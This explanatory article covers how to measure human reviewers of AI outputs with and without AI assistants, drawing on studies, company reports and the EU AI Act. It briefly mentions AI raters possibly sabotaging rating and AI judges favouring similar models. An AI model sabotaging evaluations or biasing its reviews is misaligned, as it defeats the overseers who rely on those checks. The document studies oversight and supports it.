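# Measuring human reviewers of AI work with and without AI assistance

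## What reviewer accuracy measures and what an AI assistant changes

Reviewer accuracy is the share of AI outputs that a reviewer judges correctly. A reviewer is anyone who reads or tests an AI system's output and decides whether it is correct, safe or otherwise acceptable. Much of the case for relying on AI work depends on a human having checked it accurately. Many reviewers now use an AI assistant that points out problems, gathers evidence or suggests a verdict. Their accuracy can then be measured in more than one way, and the results can differ widely.

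### Why people review AI outputs

Some reviewing happens while a model is still in training. Chatbots such as ChatGPT get much of their behaviour from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare several answers to the same request and the developer trains the model to give the kind of answer they prefer. If raters prefer confident wrong answers, the model learns to give more of them. In code review, an engineer reads a proposed change to a program before it is merged into the shared codebase, so a missed bug reaches users. In safety evaluation, testers probe a model for dangerous abilities or misconduct, and reviewers decide whether a given answer would actually have helped an attacker, or whether an agent went beyond its instructions.

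Reviewing AI work does not get easier as models improve. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) said that as ChatGPT grew more accurate, its remaining mistakes grew more subtle, which can make them hard for human trainers to spot. OpenAI called this a fundamental limitation of RLHF. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) argues that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces work that experts cannot understand. Both problems can occur at once, but they need different remedies, because more reviewers would help with volume but do very little about an error that no reviewer can recognise.

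Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, use the term "oversight gap" for the difference between how much oversight AI development needs and how much it gets. They think automation could narrow or widen this gap. It could free researchers' time for checking, and AI systems leave logs that make their work easier to audit than a person's. But people who stop doing the work by hand may lose the detailed knowledge that lets them see errors, and automated researchers produce more material to review per hour. Reviewer accuracy is worth tracking over time because which effect is larger is an empirical question, and Chan and colleagues point out that there is little data on how often errors introduced by AI escape human review.

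### Catches, false alarms and reference answers

Suppose a reviewer judges 100 outputs, of which 20 contain a flaw and 80 are sound. The reviewer flags 14 of the flawed outputs, naming the real flaw each time, and 8 of the sound ones. The catch rate, the share of flawed outputs whose flaw the reviewer finds, is 14 out of 20, or 70%. The false alarm rate, the share of sound outputs that the reviewer wrongly flags, is 8 out of 80, or 10%. Overall accuracy is 86%, since the reviewer is right about 14 flawed outputs and 72 sound ones.

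Overall accuracy can overstate how well a reviewer finds flaws. Someone who approved all 100 outputs unread would score 80% but have a catch rate of zero. A catch also requires more than a correct verdict. A reviewer who rejects a faulty program for a nonexistent problem has made the right decision but missed the actual flaw.

All of these figures require a reference answer, the verdict that the scorer treats as true. The most secure way to get one is to plant the flaw. In its 2024 work, OpenAI asked trainers to insert bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. The trainer who had inserted a bug then compared several written reviews of the altered code and could easily tell which ones identified it. Because a planted bug (a seeded error) may differ from the bugs a model makes by itself, OpenAI also used naturally occurring bugs that an earlier trainer had caught. This second set leaves out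 any bugs that the earlier trainer missed.

A software company can instead count the changes that it later has to undo or that cause an outage. But this method counts a flawed change as sound if nobody ever notices the flaw, so reviewers who approved it get credit for a correct decision.

An AI system can also supply the reference answer. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports how often the company's coding agent succeeds at tasks that staff give it, with a judge built on Claude determining what counts as success. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses an AI classifier for a similar figure. Neither company was scoring human reviewers. If someone used this method to score them, and the judge had the same blind spots as the reviewers' AI assistant, the score would omit the errors that both missed.

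### Scalable oversight and the forms that help takes

Researchers class this kind of help as scalable oversight, the use of AI to help people supervise AI systems whose work they could not reliably judge alone. The term originally named a problem. Bodkin and colleagues recount that Amodei and colleagues defined it in 2016 as making effective use of limited human oversight in training AI, and that Bowman and colleagues redefined it in 2022 as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a leading developer using the formal protocols from this research in production. Simpler forms of assistance are used daily, and they differ in how much of the judging they leave to the person.

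A critique is a written account of what is wrong with an output. OpenAI trained CriticGPT to write critiques. In one example, ChatGPT had to write a function that opens files only if they are inside a folder named "/safedir", but its code only checked whether the file's path began with those characters. According to the critique, a user could get past the check with a similarly named folder. A reviewer who reads this critique still has to check whether the flaw is real, but doesn't have to find it first.

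Evidence search leaves more to the reviewer, at least in principle, because the reviewer still draws the conclusion from the material the assistant finds. In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, describes a tool for security reviews of planned projects that draws on an index of company policies, past decisions and related systems. The tool also suggests a verdict by rating how risky a project is. Clinton reports that once the security team had gained confidence in the ratings, it let teams approve their own projects wherever Claude rated the risk low enough, so for those projects the rating went from being advice to being close to the decision itself.

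In a pre-filled review, the assistant drafts the whole review and a person edits or signs it. Anthropic starts new AI reviewers in roughly this way. In what Clinton calls shadow mode, the agents post comments for human approval until they have earned trust. A person can easily strike out a bad comment in a draft, but noticing a missing one takes as much work as reviewing from scratch, and having a draft gives a busy person a reason to skip that work.

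### Three accuracies to keep apart

When a reviewer has an AI assistant, people may mean any of three figures by "accuracy." The invented numbers below continue the example of 100 outputs.

| Who judges | Flaws caught (of 20) | Sound outputs flagged (of 80) | Correct verdicts (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer alone | 14 | 8 | 86 |
| Assistant alone | 17 | 20 | 77 |
| Reviewer with assistant | 18 | 10 | 88 |

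Unassisted accuracy, here 86%, shows whether people can still judge the work themselves. This matters when the assistant is unavailable, and it matters more if the assistant is wrong in a way that nobody has noticed. Such an error is a realistic possibility when one company's model both writes the work and criticises it.

Assisted accuracy, here 88%, describes the review process as people run it. A manager estimating how many flaws will reach users should use this figure. The unassisted figure would be misleading if reviewers always have the tool.

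Assistant-alone accuracy, here 77%, is the figure organisations are most likely to leave out, and without it nobody can tell what the human contributes. In the table, the reviewers contribute a good deal by rejecting half of the assistant's false alarms and finding one more flaw. If the assistant had scored 88% alone, reviewers could have reached the same assisted accuracy by accepting everything it proposed.

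OpenAI's CriticGPT study shows that the comparison is feasible. It tested people alone, the model alone, and people using the model, and found that the pairs wrote fuller critiques than people alone and invented fewer problems than the model alone. Company statements are usually harder to fit into this comparison. Anthropic, for instance, reported that its automated reviewer would have stopped about a third of the bugs that led to earlier incidents on claude.ai. This is a catch rate for the assistant alone, but it cannot be compared with a human catch rate because every bug in the sample had already got past the engineers and the checks in place at the time. The sample also contained only bugs, so it cannot provide a false alarm rate.

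### How much AI developers already hand to AI

Bodkin and colleagues cite statements from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of each company's new code. The Free Press Journal's *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated* reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, put the share at 75%, up from 50% the previous autumn, and said that engineers approve the code. Anthropic's share rose from the low single digits before February 2025 to more than 80% by May 2026. OpenAI measured effort instead, and in mid-August 2026 its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour.

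Reviewing has moved more slowly, but in the same direction. In March 2026 Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* announced a team of AI agents that look for bugs in proposed changes, and said the company ran it on nearly every change. The share of changes that drew substantive comments had risen from 16% to 54%, though this measures the amount of commenting, not the catch rate or false alarm rate. Approval was "still a human call". Seven months later, Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, described a further step by the group that builds Anthropic's coding agent. Claude writes about 90% of that group's code, and a classifier sorts each change by risk and determines whether it needs approval from two people, one, or nobody. The team's stated goal is for most changes to merge with at most one human involved, who may be the change's author.

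People still do some of the work. Clinton writes that Anthropic reserves human review for regulated or truly critical code, that entire codebases still require strict human approval, and that staff check a sample of the automated approvals, weighted towards the riskier ones. Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org* lists legal questions, security-sensitive code and product taste among the matters for human experts, though it says the list may change with the next model. At OpenAI, people still judge which results to pursue, and they intervened at least once in over half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in roughly the first half of 2026. But Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as writing, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

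Wang offers evidence that the Claude Code team's arrangement works. Between June and September 2026, the number of merged changes more than doubled, while the share the team had to undo fell by more than 40%. That is a respectable result for the process as a whole, but it doesn't measure what the human reviewers could catch. Neither do the team's other measures, which are the number of human approvals, the number of human comments and the time a change spends waiting for a person. Wang also notes that code review spreads understanding of the code through the team, as well as finding faults. Accuracy figures don't measure that understanding directly, though losing it would presumably lower unassisted accuracy eventually. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), the team's position is that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the codebase anyway.

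These arrangements make the unassisted catch rate hard to measure. On Wang's team, Claude has reviewed and fixed most changes at least once before it asks a human to look. If the assistant in the table worked that way and repaired the 17 flaws it found, reviewers would see 3 flawed outputs in every 100 instead of 20, and those 3 would be the ones the assistant could not detect. Clinton similarly observes that security holes that survive to a late stage are among the subtlest. A catch rate based on these remaining flaws is not comparable with the 70% that the same reviewers scored on untouched work, and with so few flaws it would vary widely from month to month. Teams can therefore keep calculating an assisted rate from ordinary records at no extra cost, but to measure an unassisted one, somebody has to set aside raw outputs with known flaws, switch the assistant off, and pay reviewers to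 work more slowly than they need to.

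## Deciding whether assisted review counts as human oversight

Paying reviewers to work without the assistant makes sense only if their unassisted accuracy matters in its own right, and people disagree about whether it does. Some think a reviewer with a good tool is still a reviewer, so the assisted score is the one that counts. Others think a person who relies on an AI system no longer provides a human check, however good the combined score is. A compromise is to keep both scores and use them to answer different questions. The choice affects what an organisation can honestly claim. In the invented example above, reviewers catch 90% of flaws with the assistant and 70% without it. The claim "our reviewers catch 90% of flaws" is true of their assisted work, and it would still be true if they caught only 20% without the assistant.

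### The case for counting it

The whole review process protects users. If an assistant points out a bug and the reviewer confirms it, the bug does no harm, regardless of who noticed it first. Nobody asks engineers to find faults without a compiler or a test suite. Chan and colleagues count monitoring tools as part of oversight capacity, alongside human labour and expertise. They compare AI oversight tools to high-level programming languages, which let developers write more complex software than they could in assembly code and still have it behave roughly as intended.

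The comparison is fair up to a point. Chan and colleagues note that compiler bugs are rare but can cause subtle problems. A compiler also has a narrower job than an AI critic, since it translates a program by fixed rules without checking whether the program does what its author wanted. Chan and colleagues define oversight as understanding a process and exercising informed control over it, and a tool can increase a reviewer's control without improving their understanding.

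A stronger argument is that when an output is so hard that unaided reviewers are close to guessing, their accuracy is a very poor measure of how well the real process protects people. Scalable oversight research starts from this problem. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested a remedy at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. Online raters working alone judged 75.1% of the sentences correctly, or 80.6% when the researchers took a majority vote. An AI fact-checker judged 87.7% correctly.

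The researchers then kept the AI's rating wherever its confidence was above 62% and had people decide the other 280 sentences. On those sentences, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. This arrangement scored 89.3%. When the raters could also see the search results and quotations the AI had gathered, the score rose to 91.3%, higher than either people or the AI scored alone.

That is good evidence for judging a review process as a whole, but weaker evidence for calling the result human oversight, because the AI settled about 85% of the sentences with no person involved. Jain and colleagues also don't claim that assisted raters make independent human judgement unnecessary. They want people to stay involved partly because AI raters might one day sabotage the rating process, and partly because people are by definition the better authority on human preferences.

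A person and an assistant also may not do better together than alone. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which human-AI combinations did worse on average than the better of the two working alone, with the losses in decision tasks. The studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect. Most of the experiments used simpler systems than today's language models, so the results are a reason to measure the combination but a poor guide to how well it will perform.

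### The case against counting it

A second check helps most when it misses different flaws from the first. In the invented example, the reviewer alone misses 30% of flaws and the assistant alone misses 15%. If their misses were unrelated, both would miss 4.5% of flaws. If the reviewer missed everything the assistant missed, the two together would still miss 15%, so the reviewer would add nothing to the catch rate. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) makes this argument about one AI system reviewing another's code, but the arithmetic is the same for a person with an assistant.

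With a person, though, the overlap in errors can change. People and models often go wrong on different items, and in the Google DeepMind study human accuracy fell less than the AI's on the sentences where the AI was unsure. That difference made combining them worthwhile, but it is lost when the reviewer accepts the assistant's answers. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants saw a model's answers to questions on which it had low confidence, where an independent human opinion was most needed, and they adopted its incorrect answers more often than not.

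Bodkin and colleagues raise a different objection. They call approving AI-written work without understanding it "meaningless", and propose auditing what people understand. They have in mind a 2024 statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which says that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. Someone who approves a change without understanding it meets this requirement as worded but defeats its purpose. Bodkin and colleagues quote a pseudonymous OpenAI researcher, roon, who wrote that staff have "really no choice" but to ask another copy of the company's Astra model to read what the first copy produced.

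A reviewer who blocks a change because the assistant found a real bug has stopped the bug, even without understanding the rest of the code. Calling assisted review "meaningless" therefore goes too far as a claim about accuracy. The objection does hold for claims about understanding, because no assisted catch rate can show that the reviewer understood the code.

It makes sense to measure what a person contributes to an assisted review if their judgement stays separate from the tool. Someone might object that the person and the tool form a single thinker. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that a notebook can be part of someone's mind if it is always to hand, easy to use and trusted automatically. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) points out that language models are too often wrong while sounding confident to deserve automatic trust,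 so a well-used one is "consulted, not extended". If that is right, reviewers who use an assistant well keep their own judgement separate from it.

### Who checks the assistant

Recchia and colleagues describe what they call a potential dependency trap. People want AI help in areas where human judgement is unreliable or scarce, but the help is useful only if the assistant is reliable in those areas. To establish that, somebody has to judge the assistant's work there, which is what people were unable to do well without help. If another AI system is used to check the assistant, somebody has to establish that the second system is reliable too.

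An organisation can partly address this problem by testing its assistant on planted bugs, or on old cases that have since been settled. A good result shows that the assistant is reliable on those tasks. Relying on it for work that nobody can check means assuming that the result carries over, and that assumption gets weaker as the work gets less like the test. Assisted review can therefore still be useful, but some human judgement, or some fact established independently of the AI, has to enter the process somewhere.

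A person working with an AI can score higher than either would alone without evaluating the AI's answers. In an influential 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people who talked with a language model answered hard questions better than the people or the model did alone, which seemed to show that people could tell trustworthy answers from untrustworthy ones by questioning the assistant. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that on factual questions, participants were less likely to be right if the conversation went beyond one turn. They suggest a simpler explanation, that people answered what they knew and otherwise accepted the model's answer. Someone who knows 30 answers out of 100, and accepts the other 70 from a model that gets three quarters of them right, will score about 82. The reanalysis was exploratory, and people may have talked longer about harder questions.

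Recchia and colleagues ran two experiments of their own, in which participants knew that the model was usually but not always right. In one, 192 people answered difficult two-option questions with a version of GPT‑4 that got 75% of them right. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. This gave no overall advantage, though it improved accuracy where the model was wrong. In the other, participants researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones. A record that a reviewer "checked the sources" is therefore weak evidence that the reviewer judged the answer independently.

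### When the assistant shares errors with the system under review

According to roon, one copy of a model at OpenAI reads another copy's work. *The Specification as Quality Gate* treats a writer and a reviewer from the same model family as two samples from one source, because they share training data, design and training incentives. Some measurements support this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors coincide substantially more when the models share a developer or a base architecture. Errors also coincide more among individually accurate models, so better models may be worse at catching each other's mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, and that AI judges give higher scores to models that resemble them.

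Researchers sometimes express the overlap as effective votes, the number of fully independent judges a panel is equivalent to. If *n* judges have errors with an average correlation of *ρ*, the estimate is *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*). *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) put a panel of nine AI judges at 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the test, whereas nine independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used AI judges to check product labels for online shops, measured a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. With those values, two judges from one family count as 1.3 votes and two from different families count as 1.5, which is better but still well short of two. Even using a different type of system may not be enough, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between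 language models and another kind of AI judge.

The most direct test for review work is Song (2026), *When Does a Second Model Help?*. Song had AI reviewers look for 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two fresh reviews by the same Claude model together found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT‑5.4 found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two GPT‑5.4 reviews, so the gain may have come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. On code alone, Claude scored slightly higher than GPT‑5.4 at reviewing Claude's work.

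Song's scoring program may also have favoured the mixed pair, because it partly matched keywords against descriptions in Korean and many of the Claude reviews were in English. On balance, the experiment supports using different models together, but it does not show that a same-family assistant is bad.

Some evidence supports having a model review its own code. In *Broken by Default* (2026), researchers took 89 pieces of AI-written code that they had formally proved to be vulnerable and asked the model that wrote each one to review it. The models recognised 70 of them (78.7%) as vulnerable, so a model can evidently notice in review what it overlooked while writing. However, the sample contained no sound code, so a model that called everything vulnerable would have scored 100%.

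The evidence an assistant sees may matter as much as who built the assistant. A reviewing model that sees only the code, with no separate statement of what the code should do, has to infer the intended behavior from code that may be faulty. *We Fixed the Scorer First, and Cluster Correction Killed Our Own Planted-Defect* (2026) cites an experiment in which different models voting on the same evidence approved 62.9% of risky proposals, while checks that drew on independent sources approved 22.9%.

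An assistant from the same model family as the model that did the work should count for less as a second check, but there is no good reason to exclude it. When the two models are related, the flaws that remain are more likely to be ones that neither can detect, so catching them depends on what the reviewers can do without assistance. Organisations should therefore record which model did the work and which one helped to review it.

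### How much of the judging the tool does

"Assisted" review can mean anything from giving the reviewer a search box to giving them a finished review to sign. The table ranks four kinds of tool by how much of the reviewer's judgement they replace.

| What the tool supplies | What the reviewer still does | How a flaw can get past both |
|---|---|---|
| Search results and quotations | Weighs the evidence and reaches a verdict | The search misses the decisive source |
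| A list of possible flaws | Checks each one and looks for others | The flaw is not on the list and the reviewer stops there |
| A verdict, with or without reasons | Agrees or disagrees | The tool approves the output and the reviewer defers |
| A finished review | Edits and signs | The reviewer signs without repeating the work |

Jain and colleagues tested part of this ranking. On the 280 sentences where their AI fact-checker was least confident, they compared unaided raters with groups who saw different parts of its output. Search results and selected quotations were the only form of help that significantly raised overall accuracy. Raters who saw this evidence scored 79.3% when the AI's own rating was right, against 71.3% for unaided raters. When the AI's rating was wrong, they scored 64.0%, against 61.5% for unaided raters, a difference small enough to be chance.

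Raters who saw the AI's verdict and its reasoning did even better when the AI was right, scoring around 85%. When it was wrong, they did significantly worse than people with no help, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. A verdict alone did less harm than a verdict with reasoning. The ranking is therefore only approximate, since a tool's influence also depends on how persuasive it is. Search results without the selected quotations neither helped nor hurt, possibly because raters ignored them.

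The results also depended on the raters' skill. After more practice, people working alone improved from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set of sentences. The quotations no longer helped raters, and seeing the AI's full output, with its verdict and confidence, made them significantly less accurate than they were with no assistant. An organisation that classes a tool as harmless should retest it when its reviewers or the tool change.

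If there has to be a line, a sensible place for it is between raising problems and deciding the outcome. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (Wang, Spinde and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar split for scientific conferences, in which whoever writes the critique of a paper would not also recommend accepting or rejecting it. The proposal is for human referees and no trial of it is reported, but the same reasoning applies to AI assistance. Reviewers who start from evidence or a list of possible flaws still have a decision to make, while those who start from a verdict or a finished review may not. An organisation that wants to call the second arrangement human oversight should have to show how often its reviewers correctly overrule the tool.

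### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets human oversight requirements for systems that the Act classes as high-risk, so it probably does not cover a developer's internal code review in most cases. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely automatically or too heavily on a system's output.

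The article doesn't forbid AI assistance, so assisted review can satisfy it. But it sets no minimum accuracy and doesn't require anyone to test whether overseers resist automation bias. Bodkin and colleagues add that the article doesn't clearly specify how much understanding it requires. Awareness of automation bias may not achieve much by itself. Raters in the Google DeepMind study received several warnings that the assistant's material could be misleading, but those who saw its verdict and reasoning still over-relied on it.

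The article is stricter about remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, such as from camera footage). Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. This is the closest the article comes to requiring independent checks, but it doesn't address whether two people who consult the same assistant have verified the match separately.

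As of December 2026, none of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, set the start date at 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and at 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards. Systems already on the market by those dates must comply only if their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

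### Keeping both figures

Most of the disagreement goes away if organisations use assisted accuracy to measure the errors that get through today and unassisted accuracy to measure what people could catch without the tool. An organisation could become completely dependent on its assistant without noticing if it tracked only assisted accuracy, and it might abandon a process that was working well if it tracked only unassisted accuracy.

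Neither figure fully covers an assistant that is systematically wrong, because reviewers who don't know about the fault will keep using it. Unaided raters in the Google DeepMind study correctly judged 61.5% of the sentences that the AI got wrong, and raters who saw the AI's verdict and reasoning did worse on those same sentences. Unassisted accuracy may therefore overestimate how well reviewers would do with such an assistant. Assessing this case requires the correction rate, the share of items on which the assistant is wrong and the reviewer is right.

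Reviewers' unassisted accuracy is worth measuring even if it is close to chance on the hardest outputs. Supporters of counting only the assisted score can object that measuring it there wastes expensive time. However, a score close to chance shows that the assistant is doing nearly all of the judging and that the organisation's own reviewers can't vouch for its judgments. The assisted process may still work, but confidence in it has to come from something other than those reviewers.

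## Testing reviewers with and without the assistant

Ordinary work records cover only the reviews that people did with the assistant, so measuring all three accuracies requires a planned test. The planner has to pick items, establish reference answers, decide who judges which items with or without the assistant, run the assistant by itself, and repeat the test later. Radiologists and airport security staff have used such tests for years, and their experience shows where each choice can go wrong.

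### The precedent from radiology

In the United States, makers of software that marks possible breast cancers, lung nodules or tooth decay on medical images must show that it makes the people who read those images more accurate. *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), explains how to test this. The guidance isn't binding, but it covers most of the decisions involved in testing reviewers of AI work.

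The usual method is a multiple-reader, multiple-case study, in which several clinicians each interpret a large set of images with and without the software. The study needs many readers because software that helps one radiologist may distract another, and many cases because a small set might happen to suit the software. In the fully crossed version, every reader interprets every case, which gives the most statistical power for a given number of cases. The margin of error should reflect variation among readers as well as among cases. Ignoring the variation among readers means treating 1,000 judgements by five people as if they came from 1,000 different people, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

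The FDA also recommends settling the hypothesis, the scoring rules, the number of readers and cases, and the criterion for success before the study starts. An AI developer that tests its own reviewers has at least as much reason to do this. A review can be scored in many defensible ways, and a developer who chose one after seeing the results could usually find one that gave a favorable result.

### Picking items and establishing reference answers

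A random sample of recent outputs shows how reviewers do on their real work, but it may contain very few flaws. Adding flawed outputs makes the test cheaper, but reviewers who notice that flaws are common may start to flag more, which the FDA calls context bias. Adding unusually hard items will make the test overstate the assistant's everyday benefit if the assistant helps most on those items. For tracking reviewers over time, a sample with extra flaws is usually best, as long as every round has the same share of flawed outputs.

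The FDA advises against adding cases based on how the software performed on them. Testing only on bugs the assistant has already caught would overstate how much it helps, and testing only on bugs it missed would understate it. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, kept only question sets on which a screening model scored below 70%. That is reasonable for studying whether people can correct an AI's mistakes, but it probably makes an assistant look weaker than it would on ordinary work.

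Reference answers should come from something other than the judgement under test. In medicine this can be a biopsy, and for code it can be a test that fails or an attack that works. Where no such evidence exists, experts have to decide, and the FDA recommends that they not be study participants. They should also work without the assistant, or its mistakes may end up in the reference answers.

Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, show how much work it takes to produce reference answers. They built an assistant that checks requests for default judgments, which courts can grant when the person being sued does not respond. At least three trained law students independently checked each of 188 debt cases from Los Angeles against seven legal requirements, and the researchers used the majority answer as the reference. The students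 spent an average of 14.1 minutes on each case, while the court's own attorneys have about four.

Even so, on one requirement the students agreed with each other only 88% of the time. If they all erred equally often and independently, each was wrong about 6% of the time. That error rate is about as large as the average benefit measured in the study, so a single person's answers would have made a poor answer key.

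The key should also record what each flaw is, so that reviewers don't get credit for rejecting a bad output for the wrong reason. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) contains solutions to problems in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and an invented language, with expert notes on where the flawed ones go wrong. Some flaws are models' own mistakes, and people or models added others on purpose. Experts considered only 222 of the 319 medical items unambiguous enough to use. Dropping the rest is sensible, but items with disputed answers are probably also hard to review, so results on the remaining items may overstate how well reviewers perform.

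### Seeded errors and fictional threats

Natural flaws are often too rare to test with, and nobody can count the ones that every reviewer missed. Seeded errors solve both problems, because the tester decides how many there are and knows where they are.

Airport screeners face an extreme version of the same difficulty. Real bombs hardly ever turn up in luggage, and people are worse at spotting things they rarely see. Many airports therefore use threat image projection. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) describes the method in detail. While a screener works, software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button and learns immediately whether the software inserted the item. If it did, the screener examines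 the same bag again without the item; otherwise, staff inspect the bag further.

The system records each fictional item as a hit or a miss. The European Union requires extra training for screeners whose hit rate is below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise staff based on their results.

Scores on fictional items matter only if people who score well also catch real ones. Buser and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million projections of fictional items shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the screeners' scores with results from nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. The scores predicted how screeners did in the covert tests. An earlier study that they cite found a correlation of 0.31 in one set of data and none in another, so seeded errors may not work equally well everywhere. An AI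 developer could check by comparing reviewers' catch rates on seeded errors with their catch rates on natural flaws found in some other way, such as through a user's complaint.

Seeded errors often look different from natural ones. Threat projection places items at random positions in bags, and screeners at one international airport thought that about a third of the images looked unrealistic. A bug inserted by hand, as OpenAI's trainers did for the CriticGPT study, may not fit the code around it. A model's own mistake may be harder to spot because the same misunderstanding shaped the rest of the code.

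Reviewers can also learn to recognise the seeds. The screeners in the four-year study saw an average of about 1,650 projections each, from two libraries of roughly 1,000 images, and the airport said that it replaced at least 10% of the images every year. The screeners got feedback after every button press, so they had many chances to learn what the fictional items looked like. In the UK, QinetiQ reviews the images for quality and consistency on behalf of the authorities, according to its *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)*. In AI review, testers can easily check for this problem by asking reviewers after the test which flaws they think were planted. If the reviewers guess much better than chance, the tester needs to write more realistic flaws.

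Reviewers behave normally when errors are seeded into their live work, but this method needs a high volume of items. At this airport's target rate of 2.9%, a reviewer has to judge about 3,450 items to see 100 seeded errors. Someone who reviews ten code changes a day would need well over a year. A planted bug could also reach users if nobody removes it, and an assistant that reviews each change first might fix the bug before the human reviewer sees it. Most AI developers would do better to give reviewers a separate batch with a larger share of seeded errors. The batch also needs sound outputs so that developers can measure the false alarm rate.

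### Assigning reviewers to conditions

The main designs differ in whether the same people, and the same items, appear in both conditions.

| Design | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Separate groups | Nothing carries over between conditions | Needs more reviewers, and the groups may differ by chance |
| Same reviewers, different items | Compares each reviewer with themselves, and nobody sees an item twice | Habits carry over, and one set of items may be harder |
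| Same reviewers and items, weeks apart | Differences among reviewers and among items largely cancel out | Slow, and reviewers may remember items |
| Unaided answer first, then advice on the same item | Cheap, and shows when advice changed a verdict | The first answer may not reflect real unassisted work |

Worledge and colleagues randomly assigned law students to work with or without the assistant. After 80 minutes of training, the two groups went to separate rooms, and neither knew about the other. Each student judged 12 cases, with a limit of 10 minutes per case, and the groups' websites differed only in whether they showed the assistant's recommendations and citations. Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and about a quarter faster. Random assignment makes such a difference convincing. Shi and colleagues recruited for each condition separately and could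 not establish from their records that assignment was random, so they treat their comparisons as observational.

Having each reviewer work both with and without the assistant, on different items, requires fewer reviewers. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) used this design to study people doing simulated office work themselves rather than reviewing an AI's. Twenty-one professionals each did the same eight tasks in random order, four with an AI assistant and four without, and about half of them had the assistant on any given task. With the assistant, the share of requirements that people met rose by 20.2 percentage points on average. Because everyone worked in both conditions, the results also show that 19 of the 21 people did better with the assistant.

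In the cross-over design used in radiology, readers see every case twice. The researcher randomly splits the cases in half. In the first session, readers interpret one half unaided and the other half with the software, and in the second session the conditions are swapped. Anything that affects a whole session, such as tiredness, then affects both conditions equally. The FDA recommends at least four weeks between the sessions so that readers forget the images, and asks anyone who wants a different gap for supporting data.

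A gap between sessions reduces what reviewers remember, but other effects can still carry over. A reviewer who has watched the assistant flag missing input checks may start looking for them unprompted, which would raise the later unassisted score. A reviewer who has got used to receiving a list of problems may search less thoroughly without one, which would lower it. Comparing reviewers who started unassisted with those who started assisted can reveal such effects. Only using separate groups avoids them within the test, and it still can't undo habits that reviewers formed by using the assistant at work every day.

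Practice is another source of error. Unaided raters in the Google DeepMind study improved with practice. If everyone in a test worked unassisted first, a similar gain would look like a benefit of the assistant. Randomizing the order of the two conditions spreads the effect of practice across both. Training before the test also helps, and Barres and colleagues gave everyone two practice days, one with the assistant and one without.

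### Why an unaided first answer differs from unassisted work

Reviewers can answer unaided and then answer again after seeing the assistant's advice, so that one session produces both scores. Because the two judgements are only minutes apart, a reviewer's good and bad days affect them equally. But reviewers know help is coming, and the FDA warns that readers may "undercall" the first reading, reporting less than they otherwise would, which makes the software look more useful. Some of the improvement may also come from having extra time with the item.

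To counter undercalling, the FDA suggests randomly choosing some cases that readers will see only unaided, and telling them which ones only after they have committed to a first answer. The selection should differ between readers so that every case still gets an assisted reading from someone. This gives reviewers a reason to take the first answer seriously, although a weak one if only one case in twenty stays unaided.

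Even a reviewer's sincere first answer may differ from the one they would give if they expected no help from an assistant. A reviewer working alone has to decide when to stop looking, and nobody will correct a bad decision. They may make that decision less carefully if they expect help on most items.

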